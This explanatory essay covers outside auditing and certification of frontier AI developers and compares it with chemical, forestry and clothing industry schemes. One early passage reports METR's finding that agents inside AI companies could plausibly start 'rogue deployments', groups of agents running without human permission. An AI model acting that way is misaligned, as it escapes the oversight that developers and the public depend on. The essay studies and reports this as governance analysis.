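According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation, the researchers in that inquiry planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said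 that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped some of their drafting and redaction choices.

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, but by mid-October OpenAI had not presented a plan. Three weeks spent attacking one monitoring system is valuable work, but its scope is much narrower than that of a standing team with access to the whole company.

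Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

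None of the four companies had a right to approve the joint report, and this was an improvement on earlier practice. But any of them could have left without public notice any time before it approved the release of its own information. Readers therefore can't tell from the list of participants whether other companies tried the process and withdrew.

Of the big American developers, xAI appears to have done the least with outside evaluators. METR lists it as a company that has supplied access and tokens, but not as a partner in risk assessment. Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House accord, agreeing to hire an external auditor or evaluator by the end of December, but none of them seems to have announced anything comparable to METR's team at Anthropic.

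### The fight over who may publish

Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were privately asking for strict control over publication as late as 5 October. One of those people said Anthropic had softened its position towards some evaluators by 8 October. Anthropic announced the METR arrangement a week later.

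The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company staff to watch the embedded teams. Another would have barred an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The fear has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a model's training methods can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of how dangerous the model is.

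Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It does reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over the full text, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

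Evaluators had already issued an open letter asking, as minimum terms, for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. METR separately proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about the limits on its access.

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, even if no one says so, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". A contract that denies the company a veto helps but can't solve the problem, because the company can decline to renew the contract.

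### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason the company gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

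Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI rejects this account and denies that the dismissals had to do with raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it remains committed to outside evaluators.

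In an open letter, the three replied that they had acted within the working norms of the time. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives when communicating with outsiders, and they denied being the source of a press article about OpenAI's newer model designs. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed auditors and not to use their dismissal as a pretext for breaking it. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

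Outsiders can't determine who is right, because Korbak says that OpenAI put nothing in writing and the company has not published the details of any breach. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate and the researchers broke a rule, their former colleagues may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, which would damage outside assessment. METR's 2025 pilot relied on volunteers for its interviews, and only one person volunteered.

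### Two designs for going further

In a 2025 technical report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum describes how outsiders can confirm a developer's findings, test how robust those findings are, or add expertise the developer lacks. The advice is sensible, but it leaves each developer to decide when it needs such help.

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an outsider assess whether a company follows its own framework. Designing such a review involves six choices: who conducts it, what information the reviewer can use, how the reviewer judges compliance, what the company discloses, how the findings affect development and release, and when reviews take place. The paper suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each choice, so a company can start with the minimum on one and do more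 on another.

Two companies could both say that an independent party reviews their compliance, even if the reviews differ greatly. One might let a single firm read selected documents once a year and then announce only that a review took place. The other might give several reviewers access to staff and records, publish their findings, and delay its next release until it has fixed any serious breach.

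Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also acknowledge drawbacks, including the risk of leaks, the expense, and the damage a bad result would do to the company's reputation. Other industries have partial remedies for all of these. Vague wording in the framework itself is a harder obstacle. If a framework promises "appropriate safeguards", a reviewer can confirm that safeguards exist but has no basis for finding a breach. A comprehensive review would make the checking much better, but the framework would still be a first-party standard.

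*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and many colleagues, proposes audits with a wider scope. Auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to compare its systems and practices with relevant outside standards. They would look at deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as dependence on AI.

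The proposal sets out a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 consists of audits of particular systems over a limited period, and the auditor still has to take a fair amount on trust. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and strong enough to withstand deliberate deception by the company. Governments might want that much assurance before relying on a treaty. The highest levels need techniques that don't yet exist. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the general baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

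The levels measure how confident a reader can be in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-4 auditor could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. METR's 2025 pilot looks closest to AAL-1 because it relied heavily on Anthropic's own answers. The embedded team should be able to reach a higher level, but only if it uses its access to check what staff say.

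A company that announced its assurance level would show how thoroughly it had been audited, which the label "independently audited" does not. Homewood's design makes clear what is to be audited, and Brundage's provides a measure of how thorough the audit is, so the two combine naturally.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

AI companies can already obtain a certificate in the full ISO sense, for meeting ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, its counterpart for electrical standards, published this standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work.

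An auditor checks, among other things, that the organisation has an AI policy and particular people responsible for it, assesses risks and the effects of its systems on people, and audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The standard has an annex of controls, and the organisation must say which it uses and why it leaves out any others. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks in between. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers.

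Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, the accredited firm whose chief executive later criticised the White House accord. Amazon's cloud business announced one in November 2024 that covered four named services, which shows why a certificate's scope line matters.

The standard sets no limit on how much help a model may give with a biological weapon, and its auditors don't have to test for such abilities. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and must apply them systematically. A developer could therefore follow every required procedure, release a model with a dangerous ability, and keep its certificate. A factory certified to ISO 14001 could likewise follow the required procedures and still pollute.

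The certificate still has some value, because a company that has never assigned anyone to assess risk would fail, and Schellman can withdraw what it issued. ISO/IEC 42001 certification has nearly all the formal features that METR's work lacks, including a standard written by an outside body, accredited assessors and a decision that can go against the client. But METR's reports contain far more information about whether a particular model is dangerous.

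### What full certification would still need

A certificate for frontier AI safety would have to apply that certification system to what METR evaluates. It would need a standard, written outside the companies, that states which abilities require which safeguards and is specific enough that a company could fail. Companies now set their own thresholds, which differ even in their baselines. Assessors would need accreditation specifically for this work, not just for auditing management systems. The planned Standards Authority might provide some of this, but its members would include the companies being assessed.

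A company can accept METR's finding that a risk is low, or that a model has plausibly crossed a threshold, and carry on as before. A certifier, however, would have to decide whether to grant a certificate, and be able to withdraw it when a new attack defeats the safeguards or the company changes the model. Withdrawal would matter only if customers, insurers or governments based decisions on the certificate. If anyone can download the model's weights, withdrawal would not recall the copies already in circulation.

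There is a respectable case that all this is premature. Anthropic says that no standards yet exist even for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Kinniment and colleagues find that the relevant abilities are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure, so any fixed pass mark could soon be out of date. There are also few competent assessors. A certificate issued under these conditions could do harm, because buyers and politicians would take it to mean that the model is safe and would stop asking questions. Brundage and colleagues share part of this worry, and warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise or fall behind the technology.

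The argument against delaying certification is that, without agreed standards or legislation, AI companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems, as experts told Reuters. The companies already choose the evaluators and decide what to redact, and these practices get harder to change once they are written into contracts. A certifier could start with duties that are easier to check than whether a model is safe, such as protecting model weights to a stated level, reporting serious incidents within a fixed time, or running the tests the company promised before a release. The certificate could name the model version and the date, and expire when that version is replaced or after a set period.

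The objection is stronger than the reply for any certificate that calls a frontier model safe, but weaker for these narrower duties. A narrow certificate would still need precise requirements. Companies don't have to wait for the science to advance before supplying them, since a deadline for reporting an incident, for example, doesn't depend on better ways to measure AI.

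## Testing whether schemes become more independent over time

People who think it is too early for outside certification of AI developers can still hope that it will come with time. The usual account is that a company's own code is replaced by an industry code and eventually by independent certification. AI safety frameworks are too new to test this, since the oldest dates from September 2023, but the chemical, forestry and clothing industries have run voluntary schemes for decades.

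### What counts as movement

The test compares a single scheme at different times. A scheme moves up the ladder when rule-writing, checking or sanctioning passes to a more independent body, and moves back when one of these functions returns to a less independent body or the scheme's owner drops that function.

Several other changes can be mistaken for a scheme becoming more independent. When campaigners set up an independent scheme beside an industry's own code, the average scheme in that industry becomes more independent, but the companies that stay with the old code have not given up any control. A law may make a voluntary rule compulsory, as Boston did with the LEED building standard. The state has then taken over, and the scheme's owner may not have changed anything. The owner can also make the rules stricter while still checking compliance itself. This may well do more good than a new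 auditor would, but the same people remain in charge of the scheme.

Survivorship bias also affects the evidence, because researchers mostly study schemes that lasted long enough to become well known. Suppose industries start 100 codes, of which 90 stall or quietly disappear and ten acquire outside auditors. The ten will publish annual reports and attract case studies, and someone who reads only the case studies will conclude that codes usually acquire auditors. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones. The three schemes described below are famous partly because they changed, so their histories can show how change happens and how long it takes, but not how often it happens.

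Some schemes have not become more independent, including the UN Global Compact and the 33/50 programme, which ended in 1995 without ever having an outside checker.

### Responsible Care: new checkers, same author

In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. People usually describe Responsible Care as the chemical industry's response to the accident, and this is roughly right. Debra Phillips, who managed the programme for the American Chemistry Council, writes that the Canadian chemical association conceived it in 1984, using principles from the 1970s, and introduced it to its members in 1986. She mentions "public concerns" but not Bhopal. Since the accident happened in December, the idea may be slightly older. Bhopal probably explains why so many companies accepted the programme better than it explains where the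 idea came from.

The American association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made Responsible Care a condition of membership on 31 October 1988. Six codes covered process safety, pollution prevention, employee health and safety, distribution, product stewardship, and emergency planning with local communities. Members assessed themselves against the codes and reported to the association. During the 1990s the association added a voluntary peer review, which more than 60% of members underwent, while the rest continued to rely on self-assessment.

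In 2002 the association's board decided that every member would need a certificate from an outside auditor for its headquarters and facilities. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), certification became mandatory in 2005.

| Question | 1988 | From 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The association | The association |
| Who checks? | Each company checks itself | Outside audit firms that the association has approved |
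| Who chooses and pays the checker? | There is no outside checker | The company, from the approved firms |
| Who sees the findings? | The association | The public sees performance figures for each company; full audit reports usually stay private |
| What follows from failure? | Possible loss of membership | No certificate, and possible loss of membership |

Checking clearly became more independent, after 14 years of argument and experiment and three more of preparation. The American Chemistry Council (ACC) also brought in accreditation bodies to oversee the auditors and their credentials. But the ACC still writes the rules itself. Its *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* applies to members' American assets "as defined by the ACC's dues formula".

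Companies could choose between the association's own management system and a version of ISO 14001 with 27 added requirements on matters such as transport risks and security. ISO 14001 itself came from outside the industry, but a working group of member companies wrote the additions.

According to Phillips, the board's reasons had little to do with Bhopal. In 1988, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond what the law required. By 2002 the law required more, and only 25% did. Progress had levelled off in some areas, and the programme fitted poorly with the way companies ran their businesses. Outsiders gave it little recognition and called for independent oversight. Some members also had customers, especially in Europe, who wanted ISO 14001 certificates, and these members hoped that one audit could cover both ISO 14001 and Responsible Care.

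Members of the American association fought over whether to require outside certification. Their association would be the first of the 52 national associations running Responsible Care to do so. Opponents said that management systems had not been shown to improve performance and would replace ethics with paperwork. The industry was also in a downturn, and members did not want another audit. By about 2006, more than 50 companies had certificates for their headquarters and roughly 100 facilities had passed, with about 300 expected by the end of 2007.

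The best-supported cause is that self-reporting no longer gave the industry much credibility. Phillips worked for the association, so her account deserves some suspicion, but an association has little reason to claim falsely that its programme had stalled and that few outsiders believed in it.

### Forestry: an industry scheme with a rival

Governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. A year later, environmental groups, businesses and social organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). Its members vote in three chambers (environmental, social and economic), each with a third of the votes. Each chamber splits its votes equally between members from the global north and south. Auditors accredited by the FSC inspect each certified forest and publish a summary of what they find.

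The FSC, the best-known independent standard in forestry, was therefore highly independent from the start and has remained so. Its own history is not evidence that schemes become more independent over time, but it is relevant here because of its effect on a competitor.

In 1995 the American Forest & Paper Association, the US industry's trade body, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). The first version set out its principles in less than a page, followed by three pages of optional measures for companies. *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program*, a sympathetic history by Sampson, stresses that the association invited outsiders as observers and critics from the earliest stages. But observers and critics don't have votes, and the association's staff ran the programme.

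Outside audits became available in 1998, and companies had about 283,000 hectares certified in the first year. Before most of the land was audited, the scheme's review panel and several conservation groups also had two foresters check whether companies' reports matched what was happening in the forest. The foresters carried out more than 50 field reviews over three years. The reviews stopped once outside auditors had taken over most of that work.

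A new 15-member board then also took over the standard and the certification procedures. Five seats each went to conservation groups, to academics and other professionals, and to the forest industry. Sampson dates the handover to 2001, while the trade journal TTJ dates the board's creation to 2000. According to both, the board became a separate legal body in 2002. In 2007, a non-profit called SFI Inc. took charge of the whole programme.

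| Question | 1995 | 1998 | From 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The trade association | The trade association | A board on which industry has a third of the seats |
| Who checks? | Companies report on themselves; an outside panel reviews the combined figures | An outside auditor, if the company wants one | An outside auditor, for companies that seek certification |
| Who chooses and pays the checker? | There is no outside auditor | The company | The company, from auditors who meet set qualifications |
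| Who sees the findings? | The public sees combined figures | The public sees combined figures | The public also gets a summary of each certification audit |
| What follows from failure? | Possible loss of membership | Possible loss of membership | The company can lose its certificate, including after a complaint from the public |

Of the three schemes, SFI most clearly became more independent. Its checking started to become more independent after three years, and control of its rules after about six. Companies expected to have more than 34 million of the scheme's 45.7 million hectares certified by the end of 2002.

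SFI's funding changed less than its governance. By 2009 SFI was advertising itself as "fully independent", but that year it disclosed that most of its funding came from programme participants, including paper companies, conservation organisations, public agencies and universities. Under ISO's definitions SFI Inc. has a decent claim to independence, because the trade association no longer controls it. Its impartiality is more doubtful, because it would lose income if many large participants left, whether for a laxer scheme or for none. The FSC has some of the same problem, because landowners pay its auditors too.

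Competition is the most convincing explanation. SFI appeared two years after the FSC, and the association revised its code five times between 1998 and 2002. Over roughly the same years, the retailers B&Q, IKEA and Home Depot announced that they preferred certified wood. Sampson reports that market research had shown that in-house management was limiting the programme's credibility. A representative of Conservation International, an environmental group that took a seat on the new board, said the FSC's success had made SFI's improvements possible.

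The FSC's limited supply also helped. FSC-certified forests supplied only about 3% of the wood available in the United States, so American retailers could not get enough of it to fill their shelves. Home Depot had at first promised to prefer wood from the FSC "or equivalent", which gave the industry a reason to make its own scheme equivalent, or at least make it appear so.

### Clothing: three schemes that people describe as one

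The clothing industry seems to show the largest shift toward independence. Levi Strauss wrote one of the first codes for its suppliers in 1991, and Nike wrote its own a year later. Each brand sent its own staff or hired auditors to inspect the factories, and kept the results private.

In 1996, campaigners revealed that children in Honduras had sewn clothes for a line named after the television presenter Kathie Lee Gifford. President Clinton brought companies, unions and campaign groups together to agree on a common code, which they published in 1997. The main unions left the group in 1998 because they thought the terms were too weak. The remaining participants then created the Fair Labor Association (FLA).

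At first, each company in the FLA picked its own monitor from an approved list. In 2002 the FLA began choosing the monitors and the factories itself, and a year later it started publishing the findings. These changes made the scheme more independent in the strict sense. Taking the choice of monitor away from companies was unusual, since Responsible Care and SFI both let companies keep choosing their own checkers.

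The next step came after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, dozens of brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations, and more than 200 eventually joined.

| Question | Company codes, early 1990s | FLA, from 2002 | Bangladesh Accord, 2013 |
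|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The brand | Companies and outside groups | Brands and unions, with equal votes |
| Who checks? | The brand's staff or auditors | Monitors visit a sample of factories | The Accord's engineers inspect every factory covered |
| Who chooses and pays the checker? | The brand | The FLA chooses; companies' fees help to pay | The Accord chooses; brands pay according to how much they buy |
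| Who sees the findings? | The brand | The public, but without factory names | The public, with factory names |
| What follows from failure? | The brand may drop the factory | The factory must correct the fault; the brand can lose its accreditation | Brands must stop buying from factories that refuse repairs, and unions can take brands to binding arbitration |

The table shows different schemes introduced over two decades, rather than a single scheme maturing. The move to the FLA partly counts as maturing, because companies that joined kept their codes but had to bring them into line with the common one. The Accord was a new contract between different parties, and it dealt only with fire and building safety in one country. The FLA continued alongside it, as did the companies' own codes on wages and working hours.

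The Accord still stands out for its sanctions. Unions brought two cases against brands in 2016 and settled both, one for $2.3 million. Neither Responsible Care nor SFI ever gave an outside party similar power over a member.

The Rana Plaza collapse is by far the best explanation for the Accord's timing. Unions and campaigners had been offering brands a similar agreement for about two years, and the danger was well known. But only two companies, PVH and Tchibo, signed it in 2012, and it needed four to take effect. Companies signed in large numbers only after the collapse.

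The inspection part of the arrangement later became less independent. In 2020, after years of pressure from factory owners and a long court case in Bangladesh, a new local body took over the inspections. Factory owners, brands and unions each hold a third of the seats on its board, so the inspected companies gained a say over the inspector. Brands and unions carried the binding part of their agreement into a new international one in 2021.

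### Comparative studies

Forestry has the best comparative research, and optimists can point first to *Assembling an Experimentalist Regime* (Overdevest and Zeitlin, 2012). It compares the FSC with its competitors, including the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), an umbrella for national schemes that small European landowners started and larger companies later joined. The competitors began without balanced boards, independent audits or regular revisions, but by 2010 all had moved closer to the FSC on such points.

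Overdevest and Zeitlin call the mechanism "benchmarking for equivalence". Environmental groups published detailed comparisons to show buyers how weak the industry schemes were, hoping that buyers would reject them. Retailers and government purchasing offices, whose reputations depended on their suppliers, began asking the owners of the industry schemes to justify them. The owners responded by closing some of the gaps, which the environmental groups had not intended. The FSC also learned from the comparisons, and introduced simpler procedures for small forests and let small owners apply as a group.

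This is a persuasive account of one industry. Its main weakness, which Overdevest and Zeitlin admit, is that it mostly compares the written standards and can't show how well each scheme works in the forest.

Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, reach a less encouraging result. They tracked the American versions of the FSC and SFI standards across 48 environmental and social issues from 2008 to 2016. For each issue, they checked whether the standard covered it, whether it set a mandatory requirement, and how demanding that requirement was. They argue that earlier scholars often disagreed because they measured different things under the name "stringency".

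The range of issues barely changed in either scheme. Both added mandatory requirements, but the FSC added more, so the gap between them widened, a pattern Judge-Lord and colleagues call "upwardly divergent". The FSC's additions were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's may have benefited them. For example, the FSC required the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples by 2016, while SFI required a written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect their rights.

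The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Much of Overdevest and Zeitlin's evidence concerns who sits on the schemes' boards and whether anyone audits. Judge-Lord and colleagues deliberately excluded auditing and enforcement and looked only at the written requirements, over a period that began after SFI had separated from its trade association. The owners of an industry scheme can copy a rival's board structure and auditing while requiring less of companies. Some disagreement remains, because Overdevest and Zeitlin think the substance of the schemes converged too, though they accept that the schemes still differed on key issues.

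By the test used here, the later study therefore measures stricter wording, not movement toward independence. Its result is still a reason not to treat an independent structure as a sign of demanding rules.

Nobody appears to have published a cross-industry count of how many schemes changed type. *Explaining variation in the multiplicity of private social and environmental regulation*, one of the few studies to compare sectors, examines why several standards compete in the same field and notes that most research looks at a single sector. Without a count that includes the failures, a claim that schemes "tend to" become more independent rests on a handful of cases that researchers picked because they were interesting.

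Some evidence suggests that schemes can become more open while industry continues to lead them. Marques's *A League of Their Own* studies how business-led schemes win legitimacy, and contrasts them with early expectations that industries would converge on schemes shared with outside groups. One example is the Global Food Safety Initiative, which judges other food safety standards and has moved a short way towards independence, then stopped. It brought in more outside participants, became more open and demanded more of the standards it recognises, but it is still led by industry and depends on experts from large food companies.

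### How optimists and sceptics read the record

Grabs, Auld and Cashore remark in *Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection* that scholars of private governance reach very different answers with access to the same evidence. The three histories show how easily this can happen.

An optimist would say that companies gave up real control even though no law required it. The chemical association made outside audits compulsory for every member despite loud internal opposition, and the forestry association gave up control of its own standard. Such changes also tend to gain supporters. Once audit firms earn fees from a scheme and customers ask for its certificate, returning to self-reporting is expensive and embarrassing. An optimist could also argue that competition made SFI more independent without making the FSC less so.

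A sceptic would point to the control that companies kept. Chemical companies gave up checking, but this is the least threatening thing to give up as long as they write the criteria. Forest companies accepted a minority of seats on the board, but the resulting rules were less strict than the FSC's. Clothing brands accepted binding sanctions only after a catastrophe, and only for one type of hazard in one country, and the inspected factories later won a share of control. A sceptic would also say that a scheme that takes 17 years to make auditors compulsory is no substitute for a law.

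These three histories don't show that schemes become more independent simply by getting older. In each industry, outsiders had to make the old arrangement hard to keep. That didn't always take a law, since SFI's owners changed who wrote the rules under pressure from buyers and a rival. The histories suggest that companies hand over checking to outsiders first, when people they need no longer take their word. Companies give up control over the rules less often, and they hardly ever let outsiders impose sanctions. With only three cases, this is just a pattern worth looking for elsewhere.

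Nuclear power's peer inspections began with the industry's association in 1979, so they are not a fourth case of a later transfer.

### The same test applied to AI

The table applies the test to frontier AI from the first safety framework to December 2026. "No change" means the function stayed where it was.

| Date | Event | Rule-writing | Checking | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework | Company | Company | Company |
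| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Governments and companies agree on an outline; each company still sets its own thresholds | No change | No change |
| 2025 | METR reviews Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage | No change | Moved once, for one report | No change |
| February 2026 | Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy | No change | Moved in narrow cases, where outside review becomes compulsory | Moved back: Anthropic drops its unconditional promise to hold back inadequately protected models |
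| April 2026 | Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy | No change | Anthropic's Trust may demand a review and must approve the reviewer | No change |
| September 2026 | White House accord | No change | Six companies promise to hire an outside auditor or evaluator | No change |
| September 2026 | Three companies plan a standards authority | Planned | Planned: certification of auditors | Not settled |
| October 2026 | METR's team starts work inside Anthropic | No change | Moved at one company, with a right to publish | No change |
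| December 2026 | Signatories of the accord agree on dates | Each company is to have its own minimum standards | Auditors due by 31 December | No change |

The February 2026 entry counts as a step back under the definition used here because Anthropic weakened its promise to hold back a model. But Anthropic had always been the only body that could enforce that promise, so the sanction didn't pass to anyone else. Someone who cares only about who holds each function could fairly record the entry as a change of wording.

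The table excludes several other developments. California's framework law is an example of law taking over from voluntary schemes. Anthropic repeatedly changed its threshold for automated AI research, but it still wrote the rules itself. The Frontier Model Forum is left out because no company handed it a function that the table tracks.

Checking has moved furthest toward independence, as it did in chemicals and forestry. Anthropic took about three years to go from policing its own framework to giving outside evaluators standing access. SFI took the same time to go from its first code to optional outside audits. Outside checking is also optional for AI companies, which can decline to have a team like METR's inside their offices. Anthropic's arrangement is better on publication than SFI's was in 1998, but worse on criteria, because forestry auditors had a common standard to apply, while METR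 has to judge each risk argument largely on its own terms.

However, AI has no equivalent of the FSC. No independent body offers developers a complete safety standard that customers could prefer, so nobody can benchmark the companies' frameworks against a stricter scheme already in use. METR's comparisons of the frameworks are a partial substitute. They show which companies omit an element that others include, but not which elements all of them omit.

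Rule-writing has hardly become more independent, since each company still sets its own thresholds. No scheme has transferred sanctions to an outside body. Six companies will have outside checking by the end of December 2026 if the signatories of the White House accord keep to their timetable and the auditors can decide for themselves what to examine and what to conclude.

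## Checking whether independent certification changes behaviour

It is hard to predict from AI alone whether outside auditors will change what AI companies do or only what the companies can say about themselves. Most of the evidence on outside checking comes from studies of pollution, because researchers can measure a factory's emissions whether or not it is certified.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

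If certified factories pollute less than uncertified ones, certification may have made their owners clean up, or the owners of clean factories may have applied because they had almost nothing to change. *Environmental Certification and the GEF* (STAP, 2020), written by scientific advisers to the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, warns that certification projects typically ignore this problem. The report found only 37 studies that had tried to measure the environmental or socioeconomic effects of certification programmes.

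Companies with bad records may also have more reason to join a programme. They are more likely to face lawsuits and campaigners, and membership of a respectable programme lets them argue that they followed accepted practice. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, call this a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. If many such companies join, a simple comparison with non-members will make the programme look harmful even if it helped every member a little. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, says the challenges to self-regulation include adverse selection, in which poor performers join to hide, and moral hazard, in which members reduce their efforts after joining.

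Firms may also join a programme when their emissions were already going to fall, a possibility Vidovic and Khanna (2011) discuss. Economists who have tried to correct for selection still disagree about how much of participants' cuts the 33/50 programme caused.

To deal with selection, researchers can follow the same plants for years and compare how members and non-members change, which removes any fixed difference between the groups. They can also use an "instrument", something that makes a plant more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect its emissions. Each method rests on an assumption that researchers can't fully test. Random assignment avoids selection, but companies rarely agree to be assigned to a programme at random.

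### Responsible Care while members checked themselves

In the 1990s, members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme assessed their own compliance, and the industry association had never expelled a member for failing to comply. King and Lenox tested whether a code works without penalties by following 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996.

King and Lenox took their data from the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American plants above a certain size must report their emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit, and judged each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

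Firms that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, as were large firms and those whose names business students recognised. From 1990, members improved slightly more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on a scale where firms' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for each firm's fixed characteristics, and they advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm. But that stricter test used little data, because it could draw only on firms that joined or left during the period.

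The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. According to the firm-level estimates, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, and members' by only about two. The plant-level estimates are more favourable to the programme, since members' plants also sped up their reductions, though less than other plants. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have directed critics' attention towards companies outside it. They also consider whether members only appeared to do worse because they reported their emissions more carefully.

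Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reached a more negative conclusion in 2013. Using data from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically similar plants of non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to about four years of reductions at that rate. Vidovic and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the early programme was counterproductive.

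The two studies differ on whether self-regulation did harm, but neither found that it helped. They can't show whether independent certification would have worked better, because the members had no outside certifier.

### Responsible Care after certification became compulsory

The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which allowed researchers to test this. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other American chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They used instrumental variables to correct for the choice to join. They found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions on average, and models with different assumptions gave the same result.

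Responsible Care covers safety as well as emissions, so certification might have improved safety instead. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and again found no significant effect, this time on the probability and severity of accidents.

Both results are consistent with certification having a small benefit. Such a benefit would be hard to distinguish from random variation, especially for accidents, which are rare. But if outside auditors transformed an industry, we would expect to see a larger effect.

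The most likely explanation is what the certifiers checked. According to Vidovic and colleagues, Responsible Care's certificate requires a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals but no particular level of emissions. Outside auditors made it harder for companies to fake such a system, but faking may never have been the main problem.

### The conflicting evidence on ISO 14001

That explanation is weakened by the fact that certificates for management systems sometimes do seem to help. ISO 14001 also certifies management systems, and the chemical association modelled its own certification on it. Michael Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* compared thousands of American manufacturing facilities. He found that ISO 14001 had attracted companies with better environmental records, and that their performance improved further after they adopted it.

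The other studies of ISO 14001 that Vidovic and colleagues review have mixed results. In 2005, Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities cut their pollution more than uncertified ones, while King and others found a weak negative effect. Some older favourable studies relied on questionnaires, and the managers who judged the results of certification were probably the same ones who had decided to seek it.

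Companies chose ISO 14001, while the chemical association imposed certification on all its members, including those that had argued against it. This difference may matter because a company that has already decided to clean up may seek a certificate as part of the effort, and statistics can't fully separate the effect of the certificate from the effect of the decision. The Responsible Care result deserves more weight as evidence of what happens when an industry adds auditors to an existing code.

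Comparisons across many programmes have the opposite weakness, because they mix very different schemes. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides of George Mason University examined data on more than 30,000 firms and, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), found that participants in voluntary environmental programmes did worse than non-participants. They also compared programmes whose members monitor themselves with programmes that require outside certification. But these programmes also differ in their rules, their sponsors and the companies they attract, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of outside certification.

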